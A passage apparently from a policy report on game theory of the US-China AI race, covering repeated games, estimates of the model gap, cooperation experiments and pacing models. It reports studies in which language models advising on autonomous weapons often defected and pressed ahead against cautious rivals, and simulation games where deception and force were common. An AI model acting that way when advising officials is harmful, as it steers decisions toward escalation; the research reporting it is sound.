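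In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) give an example in which the chance of another round starts high and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. Each side gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If cheating yields 4, grim trigger requires a continuation chance of at least 0.5, so cooperation is possible for as long as the game lasts. If cheating yields 5, the minimum is 0.6. The chance eventually falls below that, however slowly it declines, so both sides defect from the first round.

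Unravelling depends on each side being sure what the other will do at the end. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that A thinks there is a small chance that B always plays tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. A self-interested B then has a reason to imitate that strategy, because its first betrayal would reveal that it is self-interested and end all cooperation. This limits the number of rounds in which either side defects, and the limit depends on how much doubt A has, not on how long the game is. Cooperation can last even if A knows that B is self-interested, as long as B isn't sure that A knows.

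This helps less in a short race. With the payoffs of the first table (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone) and a 10% chance that B plays tit-for-tat, the proof guarantees B's good behaviour only while more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well last longer. But with two rounds left, A should hold back in the first only if it thinks the chance that B plays tit-for-tat is above one third.

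Another version of their model is closer to the AI race. Each side thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, as in a stag hunt. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, though only if each side expects it. Both sides' preferences must be in doubt, because if everyone knows that one side would always gain by cheating, both defect throughout. A government that convinces the world it will race whatever its rival does therefore removes the doubt that makes cooperation possible, even if it had intended to race all along.

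This has some experimental support. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly and found that it predicted people's behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible in a finite game if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge (both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on).

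Unravelling also fails if the final rounds have more than one equilibrium. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for long games of fixed length. The theorem applies when each player does better in one equilibrium of the single round than in another, because the players can then reward good behaviour with the better equilibrium and punish cheating with the worse one. Suppose one round of the prisoner's dilemma in the first table comes before two rounds of a stag hunt, in which each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A side that cheats in the first round gains 2 but loses 4 if both then race in the stag hunts, so both can cooperate from the start even though they know when the game ends.

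The AI race might have that shape if its last stage is also its most dangerous. In RAND's numbers, early systems might carry a shared harm of 10, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. Later systems might carry a harm of 25, which makes it a stag hunt. Each side could then deter early cheating by threatening to race through the dangerous stage. This works only if both sides believe beforehand that the last stage will frighten them enough to make it a stag hunt.

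### Dealings outside the race

In their later paper, Benoît and Krishna generalize the idea. They treat whatever follows the repeated rounds as an "end-game", and show that cooperation is possible if the end-game contains a large enough threat. For two governments, the end-game could be trade, military restraint or help in a crisis, rather than another round of the same contest. Trade suits the purpose because it often has two stable patterns: each country keeps its markets open if the other does, and closes them if the other closes its own. But if one side needs the trade so badly that it would continue regardless, its threat to stop isn't credible.

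In RAND's single-round game with $c=10$, a country gains only 6 by breaking the agreement. The agreement is therefore sustained without a second round of the race if any country that broke it would lose other dealings worth more than 6 to that country.

The calculation changes if whoever gets AGI first no longer needs those dealings. A country that keeps the agreement then has only a 50% chance of coming second and still valuing them, so they must be worth more than 12 to the country that comes second. Even this requires the winner to keep dealing with the loser for no benefit of its own. If the winner stops, a country that cheats has nothing to lose, and the linkage fails.

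Later dealings would stop mattering only if AGI quickly replaced what other countries supply. That seems doubtful in the first months. America's advantage in computing depends partly on chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and even a very capable AI would need time to build factories. A country is safer if it threatens to cut off dealings as soon as it discovers a breach, while the cheating country still needs them.

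But governments may already have used up some of these threats. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how Washington recently tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia. Washington can't deter a breach by threatening a restriction already in force, although it could offer to lift one.

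### Whether a lead of months is decisive

According to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates from 2026 are mostly close to this, but they disagree about the trend. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of China's best models, was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows the gap holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind,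 compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A narrow gap in scores is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure how many months of work separate the models. For example, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark.

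These comparisons use models that outsiders can test, which may not include the best ones. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, it scored 77.8% on a hard test of software engineering, against 57.7% for the best public model in the comparison, but the two scored about the same on graduate-level science questions. In November, Business Today's *Stop training new models* relayed a report by Axios that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models. A rival that watches only public releases could be months late in noticing a breakout, which makes the premise of secrecy more plausible than it was when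 companies released their best models promptly.

Secrecy would also make the lead longer. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that kept its best models to itself would hide its progress and deprive its followers of the outputs they use to catch up.

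In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of 13 months, or even seven, could be enough to settle the race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the first mover's monopoly as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". Every American lead so far has been temporary, but this is weak evidence against either claim, because both are about a stage that AI has yet to reach.

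A better objection is that a country has to use its lead to make it permanent. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* discusses what a country would do with a year of AGI to itself. It could sabotage its rival's laboratories, bomb them, sell its rival access, or enjoy rapid growth while the rival catches up. Unless its leaders are willing to do something drastic, the lead runs out. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a weapon of proven power, from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it never launched a preventive attack, although some of its advisers favoured one. But AI might offer less violent ways to stop a rival, such as disabling its data centres without killing anyone, and leaders might be more willing to use them.

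Views also differ on which kind of lead matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while putting them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. That strategy makes sense only if a model lead of that length isn't decisive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. If officials can't name a sufficient lead, they probably haven't worked out what a lead of a given length would do. They may still race as though every month were decisive, which is enough to make an agreement fail.

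### Signs that the race is close to one-shot

The quantity to watch is the chance that a sprint starting today would reach a decisive system before anyone else could respond. Automating AI research could raise it quickly. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the prospect of models that build their successors without human help. If the time between model generations shrank to weeks while governments still needed months to confirm a breach and agree on a response, several rounds of the race would pass before they retaliated.

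A widening gap between internal and public models would be another warning, especially if followers stopped catching up after each advance. So would the loss of trade and other ties that give governments a reason not to cheat. Preparations to disable rival projects once AGI arrives would be more alarming than speeches about winning, because they would show that a government had a plan for making its lead permanent. Continued dependence on foreign chip factories would be evidence that a second round was still possible.

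An agreement can also come closer to the one-shot case as AGI approaches, even if no one breaks it. At $c=2$, a rival has about three months to respond if AGI is two years away on average, but about 24 days if AGI is six months away. A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule could therefore be adequate when the parties sign it but too slow by the time they need it.

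## How much cooperation to expect in a single round with no institution

When a breakout can succeed before anyone responds, restraint depends on what the parties would do in a single round. Standard game theory predicts that players in a prisoner's dilemma will race. Some philosophers and scientists think rational players could do better, and in experiments many people hold back.

### Arguments that rational players would cooperate

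The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that the usual analysis ignores each player's knowledge that the other is equally rational. If A and B are equally rational and face the same problem, he reasoned, they will reach the same answer, so either both will hold back or both will race. Each prefers the first outcome, so both should hold back. Hofstadter called this superrationality and tested it on 20 acquaintances. Each made one choice that counted against all 19 others, with the payoffs of the first table (3, 0, 5 and 1) in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

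The standard reply is that A still does better by racing, whatever B does. A's reasoning may be good evidence of what B will do, but it doesn't cause B to do it.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis connected this dispute to Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers someone two boxes, an open one holding a thousand dollars and a closed one. The closed box holds a million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but whatever the closed box holds, taking both yields a thousand dollars more. A player whose rival thinks the same way faces the same problem, with the rival's choice in place of the closed box's contents. Lewis thought it rational to take both boxes, and so to defect.

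Suppose a government disagrees with Lewis and treats its own choice as evidence about its rival's. Let $s$ be the chance that the two choices match. With the payoffs of the first table, holding back is worth $3s$ and racing is worth $s+5(1-s)$, so holding back is better when $s$ exceeds 5/7, about 71%. If racing alone is worth 100 instead of 5, $s$ must exceed 98%.

Few rivals are similar enough for Hofstadter's argument to apply. Both sides must see the same game and reason about it in the same way, which is unlikely if one is ahead or is less afraid of losing control of AI. Two companies whose leaders share a background and a view of the risks are better candidates. Two governments that took their decisions from the same AI model might be more alike still, though Lewis's objection would apply to them too.

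In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier distinguished constrained maximisers, who hold back with anyone they expect to hold back, from people who always race. He argued that if people can partly read each other's dispositions, they may benefit from being constrained, because other constrained people will then cooperate with them.

Whether the disposition is worth having depends on how often people misread each other. Let $p$ be the chance that two constrained players recognise each other, and $e$ the chance that a constrained player trusts someone who then races. With the first table's payoffs, the disposition is worth having when $p$ is more than 2.5 times $e$ if half the population is constrained, or more than 6.5 times $e$ if only a tenth is. If half is constrained but racing alone is worth 100, $p$ has to be more than 50 times $e$.

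One objection to Gauthier's argument is that a government would do even better by appearing constrained and then racing. The argument therefore holds only if rivals can read a government's intentions and those intentions stay the same until the decision. Secret programmes make intentions harder to read, and elections can change them. Laws or contracts could help with both problems, but cooperation would then depend on an institution.

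### What people do in a single round

People cooperate much more than the standard theory predicts. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results. The average cooperation rate was 47%, but individual results ranged from 5% to 97%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular game.

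Payoffs account for some of that spread. In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 62 students played 15 different dilemmas for money and saw no results until the end, so nobody could learn or retaliate. Cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%. A second experiment used eight games, with cooperation rates of 28% to 49% among students and 40% to 60% among online workers. One of these games had payoffs in almost the same proportions as those in the first table: 500 for mutual cooperation, 800 for defecting alone, 200 for mutual defection and 20 for cooperating alone. In that game, 38% of students and 40% of online workers cooperated.

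The second experiment also varied one feature of the payoffs at a time. Cooperation fell as defecting against a cooperator became more profitable, and rose with the joint gain from cooperating. How much a cooperator stood to lose against a defector made no clear difference. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) had instead found, using data from 96 earlier studies, that the risk of being exploited best explained cooperation in single rounds. But when Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data using only games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff, the effect of that risk was no longer significant. This suggests that, at least among people in a laboratory, reducing the winner's prize may encourage restraint more than insuring the loser would.

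Laboratory stakes are small, but the British television show *Golden Balls* ran a similar game for much more money. Two finalists each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists in 287 episodes, with an average jackpot of £13,416. Overall, 53% chose to split. The rate was 73% for jackpots up to £500, then fell to about 45% and stayed there even for the largest sums.

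Big stakes therefore didn't eliminate cooperation, but cooperating was easier on the show than it would be in a race. A player lost nothing by splitting against an opponent who stole, because stealing too would also have left the player with nothing. Millions of viewers were also watching, and some players may have wanted to look decent.

An agreement needs restraint from both sides, which was much less common. Both finalists split in only 31% of episodes, close to the 28% expected if each had decided independently.

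### Talking first

Letting people talk first is the easiest way to raise these rates. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven 2015) reports that in earlier studies, including Sally's, the chance to meet and talk raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average. The paper also describes an experiment designed to find out why. Students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earned 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator nothing.

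When the players met only after choosing, 21% cooperated. Seeing each other in silence beforehand barely raised that rate. Two minutes of conversation raised it to 43% if the players could not make promises, and to 77% if they could say anything. Using these rates and the players' stated beliefs, the paper attributes about three quarters of the total effect to people judging whether their partner would cooperate, and one quarter to reluctance to break a promise.

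This gives Gauthier some support, since ordinary people seem able to read each other well enough to cooperate more. The game show is less encouraging, because finalists who promised to split were 31 percentage points more likely to do so, yet their opponents were no more likely to split in return. Van den Assem and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people watched clips from a similar Dutch show and guessed who would cooperate. On average, viewers rated the real cooperators only seven points higher than the defectors.

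Across many experiments, talking face to face has raised cooperation by about 1.2 standard deviations, and written messages have raised it by about 0.5. Leaders who exchange public statements should therefore expect less cooperation than leaders who meet. Even when leaders meet, a government has to judge whether the people it is meeting will still be in charge when the time comes to cooperate.

### More rounds, and payments for restraint

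In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when there is a realistic prospect of another round, as the theory of repeated games predicts. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) surveys experiments in which players did not know which round would be the last. Cooperation was more common when the future mattered enough to sustain it in theory, but many people still defected when the future mattered only just enough. An agreement therefore needs the future to matter comfortably more to its parties than the theoretical minimum.

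A known last round reduces cooperation less than backward induction suggests. For *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel had people play a series of games of four or eight rounds, changing partners between games. Players gradually learned to cooperate until a late round and then defect. With experience they defected earlier, but this change was slow, and cooperation lasted best in long games with little to gain from defecting. Governments will have no earlier AI races to learn from, so an agreement might last for a while even if everybody can see the end coming. But cooperation broke down first in the last rounds, and in an AI race those are when a breakout would be most dangerous.

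Other experiments let players bind themselves to pay for cooperation. In Andreoni and Varian's *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), each player announced before playing how much they would pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation rose from about a quarter to about half. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007) found a larger increase in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, from under a fifth to roughly half, and mutual cooperation was most likely when the two sides offered equal payments. Large enough payments make cooperation an equilibrium, yet many players still defected. The experimenters also enforced every promise, and rival governments would need another way to enforce theirs.

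### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports the experiment closest to an AI race. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In every round each player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

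Each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not.

The table shows what these rules imply for one player in a nine-round race if each side keeps to one kind of development throughout.

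| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, both players earn slightly more if both are unsafe. At 60% and 90%, both lose heavily by racing, but each is still tempted to be unsafe briefly. A single unsafe choice is enough to win against a rival who never reacts. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

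From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the 10% maximum and 56% of the time at the 60% and 90% maximums. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of risk appetite would predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. Allowing for the state of the race, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This looks like the tit-for-tat behaviour common in other repeated dilemmas, but part of it may reflect pairs that played unsafe throughout. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the link was less than half as strong as in the comparable model without one, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

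The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both sides had just played safe, players who had fallen behind chose unsafe more often, but that result was significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead tended to be less safe. The findings about rivals and race position also came from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their original predictions failed.

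The experiment still casts doubt on the hope that danger alone will slow a race. Players behaved the same when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, even though this made the winner's position far worse. But only the winner bore the danger in the experiment. In a real race, the winner's accident could also hurt the loser, which gives the two sides a shared reason for restraint that these players lacked.

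### Simulation games and language models

Role-playing games give up some experimental control for more realistic roles. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but cooperation was hard and usually came about only when governments imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Deception was common even after the parties had agreed to slow down, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

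These are the facilitators' impressions, not counts, and participants may take risks in a game that they would avoid in office. The observation about governments' role is the most useful because it suggests that agreements between companies alone may not be enough.

Language models might one day advise governments on such decisions or make some of them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,535 single-round scenarios. In one of them, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Models cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas overall, but Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. In stag hunts, where cooperation is also an equilibrium, models cooperated only 57% of the time.

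The wording greatly affected the results. When the models were given only the payoffs, without a story, they defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official could therefore get opposite advice by choosing a different model or by describing the same decision as a table of numbers.

Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the prompts for six models. Across all game types, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash because neither side swerves, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Promises of restraint could likewise lead a government to press ahead if it sees a cautious rival as an opportunity.

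### From individuals to governments and companies

Rival governments in a true prisoner's dilemma would probably cooperate less than people did in the laboratory, partly because the temptation to defect would be greater. Defecting alone paid at most about twice as much as mutual cooperation in the games of Gächter and colleagues and on *Golden Balls*, whereas those who think the race is one-shot expect the winner to gain many times more than mutual cooperation would bring. No experiment has tested a ratio that large, but cooperation fell as the temptation grew within the range researchers have tried.

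Motives also differ. A student may cooperate out of guilt or a sense of fairness, but a president or chief executive acts for other people and may feel obliged to put those people's interests first. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003), a review of experiments, found that groups also tend to compete harder than individuals in these games.

On the other hand, leaders have reputations to protect and far more than two minutes to talk. The payoffs may also be those of a stag hunt, in which a leader does best by cooperating if they are confident enough that the other side will too.

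The experiments give a rough idea of how much confidence would be reasonable. With RAND's numbers, a country should hold back if its confidence that its rival will too is above 16 divided by $c$, the shared harm from racing. If that confidence is about 40%, the rate at which the online workers cooperated, $c$ has to be above 40. If conversation raises it to the 77% seen in Amsterdam, $c$ only has to be above 21. Talks are therefore worth holding even without enforcement if the shared danger is large.

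These cooperation rates are a weaker safeguard when many developers have to hold back at once. If each party independently held back 40% of the time, two parties would both hold back 16% of the time. At 77%, two would both hold back 59% of the time, but five would all do so only 27% of the time.

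## Dividing one decision into many small ones

A government that sees a 40% chance of its rival holding back may be right not to stake its security on one promise, but it could still risk a little. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that two parties with no future dealings at stake can get protection similar to what those dealings would give by dividing their bargain into small steps. In his example, two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Whoever pays second can keep the money instead, so neither wants to pay first. If they pay in many small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither has more than one instalment at risk.

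### An exchange in ten parts

Suppose A and B each own ten units of something the other wants. Giving up a unit lowers a side's payoff by 1, and receiving one raises it by 2. If they swap all ten at once, each gains 10. If only one side cheats by keeping its units, it gains 20 and the other loses 10. Cheating adds 10 to a side's payoff whatever the other does, so the swap fails.

Now suppose they swap one unit at a time and stop for good if either fails to deliver. If B delivers, A earns 2 by cheating at the first swap, which ends the deal. If both carry on to the end, A earns 10. If A delivers and B cheats at once, A loses only 1. If A thinks B will either cheat at once or carry on for as long as A does, A does better by carrying on when it puts the chance that B will too above one in nine. In the single swap, A did better by cheating however confident it was that B would deliver.

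The incentive to carry on weakens as fewer swaps remain. With three left, carrying on is worth 3 and cheating is worth 2. With two left they are equal, and at the last swap carrying on is worth 1 and cheating is worth 2. Strictly, backward induction from that last swap still leads both sides to cheat from the start, but a side now loses little by ignoring that logic. Whatever B plans, a side that carries on until B cheats ends up at most 2 short of the best it could have done, compared with 10 in the single swap. With a hundred parts, the shortfall is at most 0.2.

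*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested this kind of division. Students played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. The payoffs and total time stayed the same, but the number of chances to change course varied. The median rate of mutual cooperation was zero when players chose once, 25% when they chose eight times and 89% when they could switch at any moment. In the continuous games, players typically responded to a defection within about 0.6 seconds, so defecting early gained almost nothing. Cooperation usually collapsed only in the last few seconds.

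Eight steps were not always enough. When mutual defection paid 80% as much as mutual cooperation, the median stayed at zero. Friedman and Oprea derived a formula that predicted the medians fairly well. Let mutual cooperation pay 10, cooperating with a cheat 0, cheating a cooperator $x$ and mutual defection $y$, and let $\tau$ be the time a player needs to react, as a share of the whole game. The predicted share of time in mutual cooperation is

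$$1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{10-y}\,\tau.$$

For payoffs in the same proportions as in this report's first table (3, 5, 1 and 0), that comes to 65% with ten steps and 12% with four. So the number of steps matters a great deal, at least when each step carries an equal share of the stakes, as in the laboratory.

### The size and order of the steps

The last swap is the weak point because there is no later one to lose, and one remedy is to make it small. Pitchford and Snyder's *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* considers a seller who won't invest because the buyer could refuse to pay afterwards. The seller can invest in ever smaller instalments, and the buyer pays for each so as not to lose the next. Martin and Schlag's *Finite Horizon Holdup and How to Cross the River* (2017) shows that such a deal can work even with a known last round, if there are enough rounds and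 the parties ignore very small gains.

Other work recommends starting small. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, split a fixed total stake between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Players earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, because a small first round encouraged them to cooperate and let them learn about each other. However, *One Step at a Time* (2020) points out that cooperation in the larger second round of that experiment was low. An agreement can address both problems by putting its largest steps in the middle. Small first steps help the parties learn about each other, and a small last step limits what a cheat can take when no later steps remain to deter it.

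Whether a party can reverse a step also matters. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study cooperation that can only increase, as when a country destroys weapons it would struggle to rebuild. Neither a cheat nor its victim can take back what it has already given, so the victim can punish only by withholding further steps. That threat requires some further step to always remain, so cooperation has to grow gradually without ever reaching its limit.

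In one of their examples, each side chooses a level of cooperation, which costs it half the square of that level and benefits the other side by the level itself. Their combined payoff is highest when both choose 1. If the next round counts 80% as much as the present one, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.56, and slowly approaches 0.8. Close to full cooperation, the remaining joint gains are too small to outweigh what a side saves by skipping a step. Two states that destroyed AI chips in matched batches would face the same problem, but if they paused training instead, each could threaten to restart.

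### Two firms that can change speed at any time

AI developers don't swap parcels, but they do choose how fast to go, and they can keep revising that choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The other quantities are:

- $g$, the speed at which safety advances, which is between 0 and 1 and which neither firm controls.
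- $D$, the distance of the more capable firm above the level that safety work can handle. There is no danger when $D$ is zero or less. Above zero, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good, and the danger grows, or at least never shrinks, as $D$ increases.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the rates at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Here $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so both firms earn more if they advance together.
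- $r$, the rate at which the firms discount future profits.
- $\lambda$, the effective danger, which is the constant risk per unit of time that would make a race starting at the safety level exactly as costly as the actual risk does.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader can slow down to wait. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance at speed $g$ and face no danger. The table shows which pattern is an equilibrium when each firm responds only to current capabilities and the state of safety.

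| Effective danger $\lambda$ | With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=1/2$ | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

Racing adds $1-g$ to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so both prefer a race to pacing when the danger is below that cutoff. A firm that slows down gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ if its rival never slows down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. When the danger exceeds this higher cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

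At $\lambda=0.9$, both patterns are equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, $r$ is 3 and one firm starts at the safety level with a lead of 0.1. If it races at once, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival slows down too after catching up, the same formulas give about 0.370. The leader therefore risks about 0.005 to gain 0.025, and it should try slowing down if it sees more than a 17% chance that the rival will follow. It risks little because the lead is small and it can start racing again.

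Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier. If the danger is the same at every distance above safety, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a danger of 0.9, racing would then no longer be an equilibrium. If safety starts too far behind, waiting for it to catch up sacrifices so much growth, and existing systems remain dangerous for so long, that the firms race even under the pacing strategy. So an agreement that would work today may fail if the parties sign it after a few more years of racing.

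These results assume that capability grows smoothly and never reaches a point at which one firm wins for good, which favours cooperation. The model shows how rivals might behave in a race they can divide, but not whether the race to transformative AI can be divided. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would have more reason to pace themselves.

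### The threat of a later race

The firms can also back pacing with grim trigger, the threat to race forever after a breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a wide range of profit functions, this sustains permanent pacing if, at every capability level the firms will pass through, each prefers continued pacing to both racing. The proof also requires that the danger never exceed $(1-g)\alpha$, because above that a firm might not want to carry out its threat. In the example, grim trigger works from 0.5 upwards if the danger never exceeds 1.0.

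The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it builds. Pacing fails at any lag if the danger is below 0.5. It holds only up to a maximum lag if the danger is at least 0.5 but always stays below 1.0. It holds at any lag if the danger is 1.0 or above.

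Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time for a constant danger of 0.9, and only 0.09 for a danger of 0.6. So when both sides think the danger is only moderate, they have to reveal their internal models much sooner. These lags don't translate well into calendar time, because if a unit were a year, the discount rate of 3 would make a dollar next year worth five cents today. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag, but their model leaves out the cost of such monitoring.

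### When stopping is final

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two firms that would each stop if the other did might still go on. In their model, a firm that stops can't restart, perhaps because it has lost its team and infrastructure. It keeps the profits from what it has built, though a rival that continues can erode them. Only further development creates danger, so the risk disappears once both have stopped.

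If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. A firm that could count on its rival's technology staying at today's level would continue until the risk of disaster outweighed the extra profit. In equilibrium, neither firm goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. The race also never ends before the point at which a firm with no advancing rival would stop.

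In one example, the two firms compete for market share, and the danger grows as the technology advances. With one of the paper's sets of numbers, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, where the danger per unit of time is 0.43. The upper limit is about 3.5, where the danger is 0.80. So even with perfect observation, competition can push the firms to nearly twice the danger that one firm would accept alone.

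If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, so each would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. If news is slow enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, that happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If news arrives faster, the firms always stop eventually. They also show that when news is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the old limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

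The firms may also doubt each other's intentions. Suppose each thinks there is some chance that the other will never stop, whatever happens. Take the same example with an average delay of 2 units. The paper's formulas then give three levels of trust:

- **Low trust.** If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
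- **Medium trust.** Between 9% and 17%, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing for ever. Neither will stop first.
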